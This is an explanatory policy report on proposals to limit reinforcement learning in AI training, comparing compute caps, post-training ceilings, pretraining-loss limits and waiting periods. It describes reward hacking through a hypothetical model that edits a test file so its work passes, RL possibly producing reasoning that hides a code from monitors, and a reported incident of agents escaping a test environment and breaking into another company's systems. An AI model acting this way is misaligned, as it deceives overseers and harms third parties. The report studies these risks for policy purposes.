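# Limits on reinforcement learning in AI training: fixed rules and safety margins

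## What reinforcement learning does to a language model, and what limiting it could mean

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an AI model by having it attempt a task many times. A program or a person scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model so that it scores higher. Developers of large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, apply RL after a longer first stage of training on text. Much of the recent progress in mathematics, programming and extended computer work comes from RL. Some researchers think it also makes models more dangerous and want a rule limiting its use. What such a rule could mean depends on what RL changes in a model and which part of the process would count toward the limit.

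### From raw text to a finished model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, used to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. In pretraining, the developer runs the model on an enormous body of text and, after each batch of predictions, adjusts the parameters slightly to improve later predictions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of what people write about, but if someone types in a question, it may well continue with another question, as a page of exam problems would.

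Post-training is everything the developer does after pretraining to make the base model useful. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) lists three methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce worked examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) pushes it towards answers people prefer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces human opinion with a check a computer can run, such as whether a sum is correct or a program passes its tests.

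Most proposals to limit RL target RL with verifiable rewards. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, an online essay about artificial general intelligence (AGI), accepts RLHF, arguing that it mostly steers a model towards using abilities it already has. The essay objects to "open-ended" RL, which rewards a model for solving hard problems. The distinction matters when drafting a rule, because a rule against "reinforcement learning" in general would also cover the training that makes models polite and willing to refuse.

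The best public accounts of the stages' relative size come from Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) report in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* that pretraining the version with 32 billion parameters took about 1.05 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour). The post-training specific to its reasoning variant, most of it RL, took about 97,000 GPU-hours, or about 9% as much. Across the family's two model sizes, that final stretch of RL raised scores by 8 to 13 points on tests of instruction following and by 5 to 6 points on complex reasoning.

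The boundaries between training stages can be unclear. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) describes experiments on a small model in which the same body of specialised text is split between pretraining and the RL stage. In a pipeline like that, a regulator would need a definition of RL to decide where it began, because the schedule has no clean break.

### One step of reinforcement learning

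RL needs scored tasks. Developers build or buy these as "environments", which are simulated workplaces with a grader. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* reports that, for programming tasks, data vendors spend heavily on companies' private code archives because these record both bugs and engineers' repairs. The developer can then give the model the code as it was before a repair.

In a hypothetical example, an online shop's checkout has a bug that applies a discount twice if the customer enters the code twice. The engineers fixed it long ago and wrote tests that fail on the old code and pass on the new. The model receives the old code and a description of the bug, then makes eight separate attempts to fix it. The attempts differ because the software picks each token partly at random from the model's predictions. Each scored attempt is called an episode or a rollout. According to SemiAnalysis'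 *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, the number of attempts per question ranges from a few to hundreds in Group Relative Policy Optimization, the algorithm that the Chinese lab DeepSeek used for its R1 model.

A grading program runs the tests on each attempt and returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If two attempts pass and six fail, the average score is 0.25. The algorithm subtracts that average from each score and divides the result by the spread of the scores (their standard deviation, here 0.43), so each success gets +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. The update then shifts the parameters slightly, making every token in the two successful attempts more probable in its context and every token in the six failures less probable, in proportion to those numbers.

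The score applies to the whole attempt, so a pointless detour on the way to a correct fix is reinforced as much as the line that made the fix. The useful part stands out only over many episodes. If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that step. The Olmo team therefore removed tasks that the model already solved too often.

The effect can be large after thousands of steps. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives the example of DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which scored 10% on a hard American mathematics competition when RL began and 71% after 8,000 steps. This training used about a fifth as much compute as pretraining.

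Morrison and colleagues found that generating attempts took 87% of the energy in the reasoning model's post-training, even though generating a token takes less arithmetic than training on one. The usual rule of thumb, which *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* also uses, counts 2N arithmetic operations (FLOP) to generate a token and 6N to train on one, where N is the number of parameters. The attempts averaged over 10,000 tokens, and the chips assigned to the updates sat idle about three-quarters of the time, waiting for them. A limit on FLOP would therefore constrain the same run quite differently from a limit on electricity.

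Researchers disagree about whether RL creates abilities or uncovers them. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, treats RL as one of several ways to draw out abilities the model already has from pretraining. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* argues that more RL also lets a model do tasks it could not do before, however long it was left to think. For most regulatory purposes the two views are close, because if no amount of thinking time brings out an ability, the model effectively lacks it until someone runs the RL.

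### Reward hacking and drift

In the checkout example, one of the eight attempts leaves the discount logic alone and edits the test file so that the test always passes. The grader runs the test and returns 1. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the task's designers did not intend. The edited test and a real fix get the same score, so the update makes both more likely. Editing a test is also easier than finding a bug and works for many different bugs, so training may reinforce it more often than any particular good programming technique. The designers can lock the test file, but they also have to anticipate other unintended ways to score well before the model finds them.

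A common precaution is to penalise drift by subtracting from the score an amount that grows as the model's outputs move away from those of the model that entered RL. The usual measure of drift is KL divergence, which is large when the trained model favours text that the starting model would hardly ever have produced. One reason for the penalty is that a grader only approximates what the designers want. The approximation tends to be fair for ordinary outputs but worse for the strange ones that appear after hard training against the grader.

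The other reason is forgetting, since training on a narrow set of tasks can damage other abilities. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) adapted an open model for legal and tax work and made it a design principle to preserve the capabilities that each phase of training did not target. They claim to have almost eliminated forgetting, and the model's overall average rose from 73.0% to 78.5%, but its coding score fell from 43.9% to 39.9%. Their pipeline included other training besides RL, so RL may not have caused the drop in coding. The drop still shows why developers have reasons besides safety to keep a model near its starting point.

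### What a rule could limit

There are at least five candidates for the quantity that a rule would hold down.

- Compute is the most familiar, since the European Union's AI Act already uses a count of training FLOP to decide which models deserve extra scrutiny, though crossing that line brings duties and no ban.
- The number of episodes is simple to log, but one episode may be a line of arithmetic and another a long session at a computer.
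- Distance from the starting model says more about what training did than about what it cost, provided that everyone agrees on the starting model and on the prompts used to compare the two.
- A rule could instead single out kinds of task: the author of *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* considers RL on real-world actions far more dangerous than RL on mathematical problems, and both more dangerous than plain language modelling.
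- Finally there is the resulting capability, by whatever training the developer reached it, which appeals to a critic in the discussion under that essay who sees nothing wrong with RL in particular except that it works better.

After choosing which quantity to limit, policymakers still have to decide what kind of rule to use. A fixed limit forbids exceeding a stated value, whatever safeguards the developer has. A speed limit of 50 km/h works the same way. It applies however good a car's brakes are, and a police officer can enforce it without knowing anything about the car's condition.

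A safety margin is a required distance between the estimated state of a system and the point where it becomes unacceptably dangerous. To set a lift's load rating, for example, engineers work out the load that would break the ropes and divide it by a safety factor. If the ropes would break at 12,000 kg and the factor is twelve, the lift is rated for 1,000 kg. Fitting stronger ropes can raise the rating if the rest of the lift can take the extra load. If an inspector finds corrosion, the lift may have to close even though nobody ever overloaded it. The equivalent for an AI developer would be to show that a model's capabilities stay a stated distance below what its safeguards can handle.

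A fixed rule and a safety margin may both reach the public as a number on a sign, but only the margin's number can change when safeguards improve. A driver with better brakes must still obey the same speed limit, while a lift with better ropes can be rated for a heavier load. The margin is more forgiving for a careful developer, but the inspector has more to do, because he or she has to know the breaking point. Rope makers find it by pulling samples until they snap, but the equivalent test for a language model is far from obvious.

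### Why the question became pressing in 2026

For years, a separate rule for RL would have seemed unnecessary. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes how OpenAI made much of its progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 by scaling up pretraining a millionfold. According to Epoch AI's figures, pretraining took 90 to 99% of training compute when European legislators drafted the AI Act. Compute for reasoning training then began to grow about tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew four to five times a year.

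SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of gains therefore came from post-training and RL alone. OpenAI's own measurements fit this claim reasonably well. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that they show little change in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, says that in 2025 RL "gobbled up" compute that laboratories had meant for pretraining.

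The evidence on RL's current share of AI training is weaker than confident claims about it suggest. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), an executive at Scale AI, a data company, says that more than half of the firm's training work involved RL, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. That figure covers one vendor's orders and doesn't measure compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds in experiments that the best share of compute to give to RL rises from about 20% to about 28% as models grow from 50 million to 680 million parameters. Leading models are much larger, so the upward trend is more informative than the percentages.

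Anyone drafting a rule in late 2026 has to allow for the possibility that RL's share of training will level off. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord points out that RL grew from a very low base. He estimates that it typically takes 10,000 times more RL to match the gain from 100 times more computation when the model is used, and he expects increases on that scale to become impractical soon. Pretraining has also started to improve again at OpenAI, from GPT-5.3 onwards.

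Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that in July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its RL training, and Anthropic reported that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments. Each company made this decision using its own criteria, which left outsiders asking what should stop a training run and what should be true before it restarts.

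### The positions and the disputes

Some people want a fixed limit on RL itself. *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* goes further than most, arguing that nobody should build AGI from RL and search (the exploration of many possible plans) until someone finds a much better plan for making it friendly. A second approach, proposed by Pachocki, is to set shared limits based on measures such as pretraining progress, which developers would not cross until their ability to monitor AI behaviour reached an agreed milestone. A third approach is to require a safety margin, largely regardless of the training method. According to one reply to *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, a dangerous capability can be acceptable if the safeguards around it are strong enough.

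They disagree on four points. The first is whether anyone can measure RL well enough to cap it, since compute, episodes and drift can give different measurements of the same run. The second is whether danger grows with the amount of RL or depends mainly on the tasks, the graders and the resulting capability. The third is whether supporters of margins can accurately estimate what a model can do and what its safeguards can withstand, since an error in either estimate could use up the margin unnoticed. The fourth is which regime an outside inspector could check at a company with strong commercial reasons to keep training.

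## The case for a fixed limit on reinforcement learning

Supporters of a fixed limit see its main strength as enforceability, since an inspector can apply it without judging the quality of a company's safeguards. They also argue that it can take effect before training starts. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, say they would prefer to restrict training according to what the finished system can do, but that nobody can confidently predict this beforehand. A developer does know roughly how much compute a run will use before it starts. If the authorities wait for a test of the finished model, a dangerous model already exists by the time it fails, and they then have to control every use of it as well as any further training.

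A number also leaves less room for argument than a word like "adequate". Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons. Neither government had to decide whether the other's weapons programme was reasonable. They still disagreed for years over how to work out a bomb's yield from seismic readings, and the treaty entered into force only in 1990. But better instruments and site visits could help settle that dispute, because it was about measurement.

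The third argument is fairness. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, argues that a slowdown based on compute would apply to all the leading companies equally, so a government could not use it to punish one it disliked. Bribery would also be easier to catch, because it would be clear whether a company had exceeded the limit.

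A fixed limit would also help politically, because it would at least give supporters and opponents a specific proposal to argue about. Leading AI companies and many of their employees now say they want to "pace" AI development, but Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knows what this means, which lets opponents accuse supporters of wanting things they don't want.

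### How existing laws count RL

California and the European Union already count RL compute, although neither uses the count to forbid training. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP). The statute explicitly counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A developer above this threshold must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, it must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

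The EU AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act presumes that a model above it has "high-impact capabilities", and the provider must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce any systemic risks and report serious incidents. The count covers compute used in activities intended to enhance the model's capabilities before deployment. The Act's recitals give pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. RL isn't among them but fits the description. Crossing the threshold doesn't by itself stop training or deployment, though the Commission can order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model.

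Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that further trains someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model, as a rule of thumb, if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the threshold for modifying it would be 10²⁴ FLOP. The RL that produced R1-Zero used about a fifth as much compute as pretraining, or roughly 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Another company could therefore have carried out that whole run and stayed below the threshold.

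Supporters of a limit can build on these laws, which already require companies near the thresholds to count their FLOP. But when a developer trains its own model, both laws combine RL and all other compute in a single total. An official who sees a total of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP can't tell whether RL was a twentieth of it or half, so a limit on RL would require a separate count.

### A ceiling on post-training compute

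Scher and colleagues do propose a separate limit for post-training. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit organisation that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, which their draft defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any post-training run above 10²³. RL explicitly counts as training. For anything above 10²² FLOP, the developer would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, who could examine the code and data and reject the run.

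The post-training ceiling would be tighter for larger models. Generating a token takes about 2N operations and training on it takes 6N, where N is the number of parameters. For a model with 32 billion parameters, like the larger Olmo 3, a 10,000-token attempt would therefore use about 2.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, and the ceiling would allow around 39 million attempts. A model with ten times as many parameters would get a tenth as many. DeepSeek's R1-Zero run would have used about six times the compute the ceiling allows.

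The drafters set a second, lower cap for a reason that has little to do with RL. They count between 50 and 100 models that had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, many of them with parameters that anyone can download. Nobody can stop people from using those models, but a coalition might be able to stop people from making large modifications to them. The lower cap is meant to do that, and it would restrict a long run of ordinary fine-tuning just as much as RL. Someone who thinks RL is especially dangerous would need a different argument for the cap, and might well choose a different number.

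The draft would restrict any run above 10²² FLOP to techniques on an approved list, so the coalition's technical staff could limit RL more directly by leaving a particular RL algorithm off the list. They could also grant exceptions for activities they considered safe and, in an emergency, change the ceilings immediately for up to thirty days without further approval. These powers would probably be useful, but they bring back some of the discretion that a fixed number was supposed to remove.

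The draft would keep every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s in monitored facilities, to make secret training impractical. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need two years at full speed to reach the pretraining ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, but only about ten weeks to reach the post-training ceiling, which covers RL. Both would take longer in practice because chips run well below full speed. The hardware restriction still protects the pretraining ceiling much better than the post-training one.

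A fixed compute limit also allows more capable models as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the same amount of compute would achieve in two years what takes nine times as much today. They therefore propose restricting research into better algorithms too, though they concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. This restriction would greatly complicate a proposal whose appeal was its simplicity.

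Earlier proposals focused on training compute as a whole. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023) offered a draft moratorium that borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Another proposal from that year, the "0.2 OOMs/year target", would have limited the rate of growth instead. An OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten. The target would have let the largest training runs grow by about 58% a year, or tenfold every five years. When compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, it was growing at least twelve times as fast as the target would have allowed.

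A growth limit is easier for companies to accept because they can keep training larger models. But a growth limit on RL would reward a company for doing as much RL as possible just before the limit began, since its later allowance would grow from a higher base.

### Avoiding open-ended RL

*AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, written around the end of 2024, gives a reason for RL to have a limit of its own. It argues that a model trained to predict human text has little pressure to exceed human ability. The model picks one token at a time, and even when software strings many predictions together to solve a harder problem, a person can read the intermediate text. The paper identifies nothing in such training that would teach a model to deceive people as part of a long-term plan.

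With RL, training rewards the result of a whole attempt, so it can reinforce steps that achieve nothing by themselves. In the checkout example from the previous section, if the model opens the test file, edits the test and passes, the update reinforces opening the file along with the rest. Over many attempts, training favours early steps that set up later success, which is a form of planning. The score also doesn't depend on whether the written reasoning is honest. If some odd phrasing helps the model reach a correct answer, training will make that phrasing more likely even if a human reader misunderstands it. And because the score is for solving the problem, human performance is no longer a natural stopping point.

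The author would therefore ban open-ended RL at any scale but keep RLHF and software that calls a model many times. The resulting systems would be weaker, which the author considers an advantage because society would have more time to adapt.

One commenter replied that developers mostly train models to follow instructions and give correct answers, which seems about as safe a target as any, and that people would in any case turn a capable model into an agent by telling it to keep pursuing a goal. The author was more worried about RL on real-world tasks and expected it to become common soon. That prediction has held up well, as developers now routinely train models in simulated workplaces where they repair code and run programs.

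A second commenter, a machine-learning researcher, made a more serious objection. Suppose a large model learns to do modular arithmetic (finding the remainder after a division) without writing anything down. A small model can't manage this, so RL teaches it to work through the problem in writing until it does equally well. The researcher would rather have the small model, because the large one leaves no written steps to read. The small model couldn't solve these problems before RL, so its answers probably depend on its written steps, and one can check by changing a step and seeing whether the answer gets worse.

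This argument is good when a model needs its written steps to solve the problem. It gets weaker as models improve, because a model that can solve the problem without them could write any explanation. The researcher suggested occasionally rewording the text during training so that it could not carry a hidden code. The author doubted that this would work against strong enough incentives.

Their deeper disagreement was over whether to treat a system's level of ability as fixed. The researcher compared two systems with the same ability, assuming companies would reach that ability one way or another. The author thought the first priority was not to reach a dangerous level at all. Who is right about a ban depends on what companies would do with the compute it freed. The researcher expected reasoning models to make larger base models less attractive, and that seems to have happened for a while,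 if OpenAI really did build 18 months of models on GPT-4o. Pretraining at OpenAI has since improved again. If companies switch between the two methods this readily, a ban on open-ended RL alone could lead them to put much of the money back into larger base models, which the researcher trusts least.

A ban would also need to define which RL it covers. The author separates RLHF from open-ended RL by purpose, since RLHF is meant to make a model helpful and open-ended RL is meant to make it more capable. In Olmo 3, however, the final stretch of RL raised scores for following instructions more than scores for complex reasoning. An inspector would have to decide which purpose that run served, and a fixed limit is supposed to avoid disputes over purpose.

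### Limiting RL through the compute budget

The AI Futures Project has proposed ways to restrict RL without defining it. The simplest is a temporary pause on improving the most capable models. A more lasting option would require each leading American company to use at least, say, 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research whose results it publishes. Auditors working inside the company would check these percentages.

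After meeting the two minimums, a company with 100 units of compute would have 5 left for everything that makes its models more capable: pretraining, experiments, AI assistants that write research code, and RL. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes an illustrative company that uses 64% of its compute for such work. If a quarter of that went to RL, the company would have used 16 units for RL before the rule. With the same proportions under the rule, RL would get 1.25 units. The company could raise that to 5 by stopping pretraining and all its other research, but RL would still have fallen by more than two-thirds.

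The minimums don't guarantee this result. A company that used only 4 units for RL before the rule could keep using 4 by giving up nearly everything else, at least until it needed a new base model. A percentage limit also allows more RL as a company's compute grows. If a company triples its compute by building new data centres, its RL allowance rises from 5 units to 15, and a rival ten times its size is allowed ten times as much. AI Futures would have the government measure capabilities and adjust the percentages accordingly. That helps, but a company could no longer know its allowance years ahead.

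Auditors would also have to distinguish RL from serving customers. Generating attempts can use most of the energy in RL and, from a distance, looks much like answering customers' questions. A company could pay another firm to generate and grade the attempts, report the compute as customer service, and buy the results for training. AI Futures would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data.

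Larsen and Dean, writing for the same group in November 2026, propose that companies log every workload, including which model was involved and whether the output goes into training. RL attempts would count as internal use, and an independent auditor would verify the published totals. Once this accounting is in place, they suggest a 15% cap on compute for work that improves capabilities. They estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an AI-driven surge in AI research by about a year. They think that is probably too short to prevent AI from taking over, but they want to use the year to set up something more durable.

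The safety minimum is similarly hard to define, since much research improves both safety and capabilities. AI Futures would require companies to publish the work, so a company that used its safety allocation to improve its models would use its own resources but share the benefit with its competitors. But researchers may avoid testing the company's most advanced methods if they have to publish the code, so AI Futures would allow some exceptions and begin with a minimum of only 5%. In its projections, AI Futures assumes that even the full 25% minimum would improve capabilities as much as another 5 units spent on them directly, which doubles what the rule appears to allow.

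One objection to any American limit is that Chinese companies would catch up. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company might draw level around six months into a unilateral American pause, which is one reason they want a treaty. AI Futures estimates about a year, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* similarly estimates that China is six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 behind if it couldn't follow the United States so closely. It expects the United States to lose part of its lead under limits on compute, but probably not all of it. Each further step in capability takes several times more compute, so even a large cut in compute sets a country back less than one might expect. If these estimates are about right, a country could start with a limit of its own, but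 it couldn't keep a severe one for long without an agreement.

### Making new models wait

As an alternative to the two compute minimums, AI Futures suggests that companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to help with AI research. This would not limit the amount of RL, but it would restrict the tools that researchers use to prepare it. If a company finished a model in January, its engineers could not use that model to write practice tasks or grade attempts for its successor until October, though they could still use an older model.

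The rule would have its greatest effect if AI were dramatically speeding up research, because using an old model would then be the biggest disadvantage. AI Futures hopes that people who doubt such a speed-up is coming will accept the rule, since they would expect it to be little burden. The rule would also delay the point at which a capable but untrustworthy model could tamper with the training of the next one. However, it would need careful wording. During RL, a model generates the attempts it learns from, so someone could argue that every RL run involves a new model assisting with AI research. Read that way, the rule would ban RL altogether, which AI Futures clearly doesn't intend.

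Anthropic is trying a much shorter wait. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several voluntary measures in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which also includes "speed limits" on AI improving itself among five principles for future legislation. Under Anthropic's version, described in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the company will wait 14 days after training ends before using a model that advances the frontier for research meant to make the next generation more capable. During that time, it may still use the model for security and safety work once it has judged the model safe to use internally.

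Amodei wants the law to go further. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that he recommends a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic may lengthen its own wait. He argues that even a short delay keeps a new model from immediately starting work on its successor and gives human researchers time to study the new model. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he would block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, rather than limit compute, and he presents Anthropic's own measures as experiments that the company may later drop.

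Fourteen days is about a twentieth of the nine months that AI Futures suggests, and it is also short compared with the time between Anthropic's releases. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article from Tech Trenches, notes that the company released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 48 days apart. At that pace, if each release counted as a large enough advance, a wait of 60 to 90 days could mean a newer model was ready before researchers were allowed to use the previous one. A 14-day wait would leave them most of the 48 days to use it.

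The newsletter's main complaint is that Anthropic itself decides which work is safety research and which is meant to improve capabilities. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have access much like an employee's, and they could easily check when a model finished training and when people started using it. But suppose on the fifth day an engineer has the new model fix a training script that the safety team shares with the team preparing the next RL run. The evaluators would know what the model did, but they would still have to decide whether using it that way broke the rule.

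## The case for limiting pretraining progress instead

Jakub Pachocki thinks the limit should apply to pretraining instead of RL. In an essay that OpenAI published on 22 November 2026, he argues that pretraining creates a model's abilities and that RL mostly draws them out. If he is right, limiting pretraining would control which abilities a model has, whereas limiting RL would only affect how soon a company can use them. Under his rule, inspectors also would not have to judge the purpose of a piece of research, because they would measure the base model's score on a test text.

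### Log-perplexity

The number is log-perplexity, also known as loss. To measure it, a developer has the model predict text it has never trained on, one token at a time. At each position, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next. This penalty is zero if the probability was 100%, and it grows as the probability shrinks. Log-perplexity is the average penalty over the whole text.

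A model might give the correct tokens at four places in a computer program probabilities of 90%, 50%, 10% and 80%. With natural logarithms, the penalties are 0.11, 0.69, 2.30 and 0.22, which average 0.83. If a better model raises the third probability to 20% and matches the others, its penalty on that token falls to 1.61 and its average to 0.66. As is typical, most of the average comes from the one hard token. Any decent model can predict a closing bracket, so a strong model improves mostly on the tokens that depend on what the program is for.

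Pachocki gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4, which could make good use of written reasoning. OpenAI had spent more than a year giving its models unsolved math problems, and the groundbreaking results began with a model at about 0.76. He expects further transformative abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be.

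These steps look small. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 assigned the right token a geometric mean probability of 37%, and the model that produced the mathematics assigned it 47%. A model at 0.68 would assign it 51%.

### A limit that moves with monitoring

Pachocki wants companies to agree on a first common limit, based on perplexity "and other measurements", and to stay behind it until they reach a milestone, specified in advance, in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. Further limits would work the same way. The limit is fixed until companies reach the milestone, but like a safety margin, it can change as monitoring improves.

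The essay doesn't say where the first limit should be, but the companies would have little time to decide. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese AI news outlet, GPT-6.2 Astra is at 0.761 and an unreleased OpenAI model from November is at 0.732. That is almost halfway from Astra to 0.70, and another step of the same size would reach the edge of the range that worries Pachocki.

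He considers this urgent because AI may soon speed up pretraining research. He saw solutions to long-standing mathematical problems arrive one after another in a single chat thread, and thinks a similar run of discoveries in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. He expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring too, but probably not fast enough to keep up. He attributes OpenAI's steep progress in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, although AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models.

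Unlike a compute limit, a loss limit wouldn't loosen as algorithms improve, because a stronger base model predicts text better no matter how little compute went into training it. Compute thresholds already miss some leading models. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, but 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said most Claude models released in 2026 took less than that to train, including some that advanced the frontier.

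According to 机器之心, Pachocki sees other advantages in measuring loss. Models soon reach the top of most benchmarks, while loss can keep falling, and its fall may signal abilities that nobody has thought to test for. A company can also measure loss before RL starts. That should appeal to people who think models learn to misbehave during RL, since the inspector could stop a run before that stage.

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, endorsed the idea on the company's behalf in *People must remain in control of the future*. They say that keeping people in control is a reason both to go on building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They propose perplexity as a basis for the thresholds. The first criterion for passing a threshold would be monitorability, meaning how reliably people or other models can detect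 bad behaviour.

### The weaknesses Pachocki concedes

Pachocki admits that companies can't simply compare their losses, because they use different test texts and training data. They also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one company's software splits a 1,000-character file into 250 tokens and its model has an average loss of 0.8 per token, for a total of 200. Another company's software splits the same file into 200 longer tokens, and its model averages 1.0, which also totals 200. The two models predict the file equally well, but a rule with a limit of 0.9 per token would stop only the first.

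Dividing the total by the length of the file instead of the number of tokens removes this difference. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggests doing so in a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes. Microsoft didn't need to do this itself, because it uses OpenAI's tokens and had permission to use OpenAI's test set. Its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, written for the AI Futures Project, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think that a third party could fairly easily make a test set for all the leading companies. This is probably right technically, although somebody would have to choose the text. OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, because that is what its researchers rely on most. A limit measured on code would be less informative about a model's knowledge of,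 say, virology.

Loss also doesn't correspond to any task people care about. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which value. He can therefore expect something important near a loss of 0.70 but can't tell a regulator what a model at 0.71 would be unable to do. Mowshowitz adds that the mathematical breakthroughs may not have come from the lower loss, since nearly everything about the models was improving at the same time. Larsen and colleagues are less troubled by this because they want a slowdown now, whatever level the models have reached.

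Some text is also impossible to predict. A programmer could have named a variable "total" or "amount", and no amount of intelligence will reveal which. The loss on any test text therefore has a floor above zero, and nobody knows where it is. If the floor for OpenAI's test text were 0.60, a fall in loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38% of the avoidable error. If it were 0.30, the same fall would remove 13%. Pachocki expects smaller and smaller gains in loss to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor, so limits set at equal intervals of loss could allow larger and larger leaps.

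The last weakness he names is that perplexity doesn't capture advances outside pretraining, above all written reasoning, which has made models far more capable. Anthropic's reply focuses on this weakness.

### Anthropic's loss curve and its first objection

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the disclosure by publishing Anthropic's own curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he thinks it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

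Anthropic's loss fell slowly at first, from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for three successive Sonnet models between June 2024 and February 2025. It then dropped to 0.250 by April 2026 and to 0.225 for an unreleased model in November, which Kaplan says is the strongest Anthropic uses internally. The companies measured different things, so losses can be compared only within each company, even though Anthropic's look far better than OpenAI's.

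His first objection is that RL can make a model much more capable without changing its base model's loss. To show this, he compares loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The table gives some of the values 机器之心 took from his charts.

| Model | Loss on its own company's test | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
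| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

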